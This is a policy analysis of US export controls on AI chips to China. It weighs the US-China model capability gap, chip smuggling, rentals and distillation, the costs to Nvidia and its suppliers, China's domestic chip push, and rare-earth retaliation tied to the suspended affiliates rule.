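The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures run to about the end of 2025.

From January to about May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This gap is an indirect measure of China's lag, because most of the best open models are Chinese. When a Chinese model leads the open group, China as a whole can be no further behind than that model, and it may be closer if a Chinese company has a better model that it has not published.

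The estimated gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how analysts measure it. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in December, and American models scored 148 in April and 152 in July. The gap is five months if the Chinese model is compared with the July model, eight if it is compared with the April model, and six and a half if a line is drawn between the two. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the last approach and fits smooth lines to each country's results, because companies release models in jumps. All three methods leave out models that American companies have built but not yet released.

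Other assessments disagree by more than these definitions can explain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The assessments differ partly because many benchmarks have a ceiling. Two models that both answer 95 percent of the questions correctly look equal even if one is much better at work the test does not cover.

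Claims about individual models need the same caution. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and called it comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the researcher Chris McGuire agreed that it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open one, but he disputed Moonshot's comparison, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

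Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 leading figures in Chinese AI put the chance of overtaking American laboratories within three to five years at below 20 percent, and cited limited computing power as a reason. Huawei, which sells chips, claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Developers may exaggerate the shortage to win subsidies or looser rules, and Huawei has an obvious reason to play it down. But developers still buy Nvidia chips when they can, which supports their account.

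### Whether strong Chinese models prove the controls failed

Critics of the controls often argue that China would not have such good models if the controls worked. The computing figures make the quality of those models harder to explain. If methods improve fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed in 2025, a developer with a seventh of its rival's computing power should be about 17 months behind. A developer with almost half its rival's computing power should be seven months behind.

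DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the controls tightened in October 2023. V3 showed that the 2022 limits were too loose, but it is little evidence about the later ones. Chips bought before then are a weaker explanation for China's newer models each year. Kimi K3 came out almost three years after BIS blocked the H800, too long for old stock to be the full explanation.

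Another reply is that Chinese developers use smuggled chips and rent others abroad. If so, chips may still be important despite the good Chinese models, but developers got around the controls, which is itself a kind of failure. Defenders of the controls cannot attribute the models to huge numbers of smuggled and rented chips and also claim that China is severely short of computing power. They can argue that better enforcement would achieve more, and the restriction on large rentals will test that.

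Chinese developers also copy from American models. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation needs little computing power. Training a model of 100 billion weights on a million answers of 5,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.003 percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can copy only models that others have already released, which fits the pattern of Chinese models arriving a few months later and seldom leading. Chip controls alone cannot keep the copied abilities out of China, and American companies would have to detect the copying and block it.

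The national ratio may also be the wrong comparison. American companies use many of their chips to serve paying customers, while China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, Epoch AI estimates. A Chinese developer with few chips can still put most of them into one good model, so the controls may limit how many people can use the model more than they limit its quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument in advance, expecting China to match American models that year but saying that the larger American stock of chips would matter more for the economy and security. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also treats the controls as being about advanced AI and the computing power behind it rather than semiconductors as such.

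Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier open models, largely because of the export controls. A company that cannot serve the whole world from its own data centers has good reason to let others run its models on theirs. If Rhodium is right, the controls helped create a form of competition that American companies find hard to match on price.

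The last reply is that the controls take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using old chips and each new generation widens the gap. This is plausible, but without a deadline it could excuse any result. Huawei's foreign memory should run out in 2026, and operators abroad have until February 2027 to get licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies. Suppose that by the end of 2027 both sources are much reduced and copying is under control. If Chinese models are still only four months behind, it will be hard to argue that a shortage of chips delays them much. If the gap grows to a year or more, the defenders will have been right to ask for patience. Large sales of H200s in the meantime would make this test unreliable.

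### What the controls have cost American companies

Nvidia's annual reports show that its sales to China, including Hong Kong, grew from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Over the same period, China's share of its revenue fell from 26 percent to 13 percent. If that share had stayed at 26 percent, China would have accounted for about $34 billion of the later year's revenue, twice the actual amount.

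The $17 billion difference is a poor estimate of Nvidia's loss because TSMC could not make enough chips to meet demand, and many of the chips Nvidia could not sell in China went to buyers elsewhere. The damage is clearer for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China and few buyers elsewhere wanted. Besides the $4.5 billion charge it took in early 2025, Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would miss about $8 billion of sales in the next. It sold no H20s in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs, but sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million on its comparable chip.

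These sums are large for Nvidia but not crippling. Its data center computing revenue in the quarter without any H20 sales to China was $33.8 billion, 50 percent more than a year earlier. The cost could become more serious if the worldwide shortage ends and Nvidia needs Chinese customers to keep production up.

Smaller suppliers may have suffered more in proportion. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024) uses supply-chain records to compare American suppliers of Chinese companies placed under US export controls with similar suppliers whose customers were not affected. After the controls were imposed on a customer, the affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment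 also fell. They were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

The study measures how export restrictions affected listed companies in many industries and doesn't isolate the effect of the AI chip rules. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Still, the study is evidence that the restrictions cost companies more than the sales they forbid.

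### China's drive for its own chips

China wanted to build its own chip industry long before the controls, which critics often say pushed it to do so. BIS wrote in the December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades. In 2014 China set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for far greater self-sufficiency.

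The size of China's national chip funds is a rough measure of how state investment changed after the 2022 controls. The second fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, 1.5 times as much as the first. The third, in 2024, had 344 billion, 1.7 times as much as the second. By this measure, state funding grew only a little faster after the controls than before them. But the funds are only one part of Chinese support for the industry, and the second came after the United States had already restricted the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

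The controls changed the behavior of Chinese chip buyers more than that of the government. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to accept domestic chips, which were slower and had worse software. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon reached a market value of about a trillion yuan even though, according to China AI Dispatch, it "has barely shipped anything". Investors evidently expect its market to stay protected.

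More customers should also improve the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI has described as bug-prone, badly documented and unstable. Better software is probably the most lasting help the controls have given Huawei, because it would remain even if the United States allowed every sale.

But the controls also keep Chinese chipmakers from getting the machines and memory they need to serve those new customers. So far the supply shortage has mattered more than the boost to demand, as Huawei's sold-out production shows. Epoch AI estimates that China remains 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese firms learn to make the machines themselves.

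### Rare earths and the suspended affiliates rule

China has answered American controls with its own. In December 2024, a day after the memory and equipment rule took effect, it generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In November 2025, it suspended that ban for a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a further suspension until January 27, 2027. A separate ban on sending goods with military uses to American military users is still in force.

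Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, gave China more leverage. Some of them are essential to strong magnets, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require licenses to export seven of them. On September 29, BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, and ten days later China announced much wider export controls.

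The affiliates rule covers any company at least half owned by listed companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) explains that their holdings are added together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 25 percent, the firm falls under the restrictions even though neither controls it. This would stop listed companies from ordering through subsidiaries that BIS has not named. The rule matters more for chipmaking equipment and ordinary goods than for the best AI chips, which already need a license if the buyer's parent is Chinese. Applied Materials expected the rule to cost it about $600 million in sales in its 2026 financial year.

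China's October controls added five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. They also covered goods made outside China, as the American foreign direct product rule does. Certain foreign-made magnets and materials would have needed a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A German firm could have needed Beijing's permission to export $10,000 worth of magnets containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths.

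Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The affiliates rule was due to return automatically after November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the American suspension until January 10, 2027. China announced that it would extend the suspension of its rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China never suspended the licenses it introduced in April 2025, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they still cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the magnets in missiles and electric cars.

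It is hard to say how much of this retaliation the chip controls caused. Beijing was also responding to tariffs, and it could hardly have drafted the October rules in ten days. But the matching dates show that the affiliates rule has become a bargaining tool. BIS had presented the rule as a way to close a security loophole, but the loophole has stayed open for more than a year because closing it could cut off American manufacturers' supply of rare earths.
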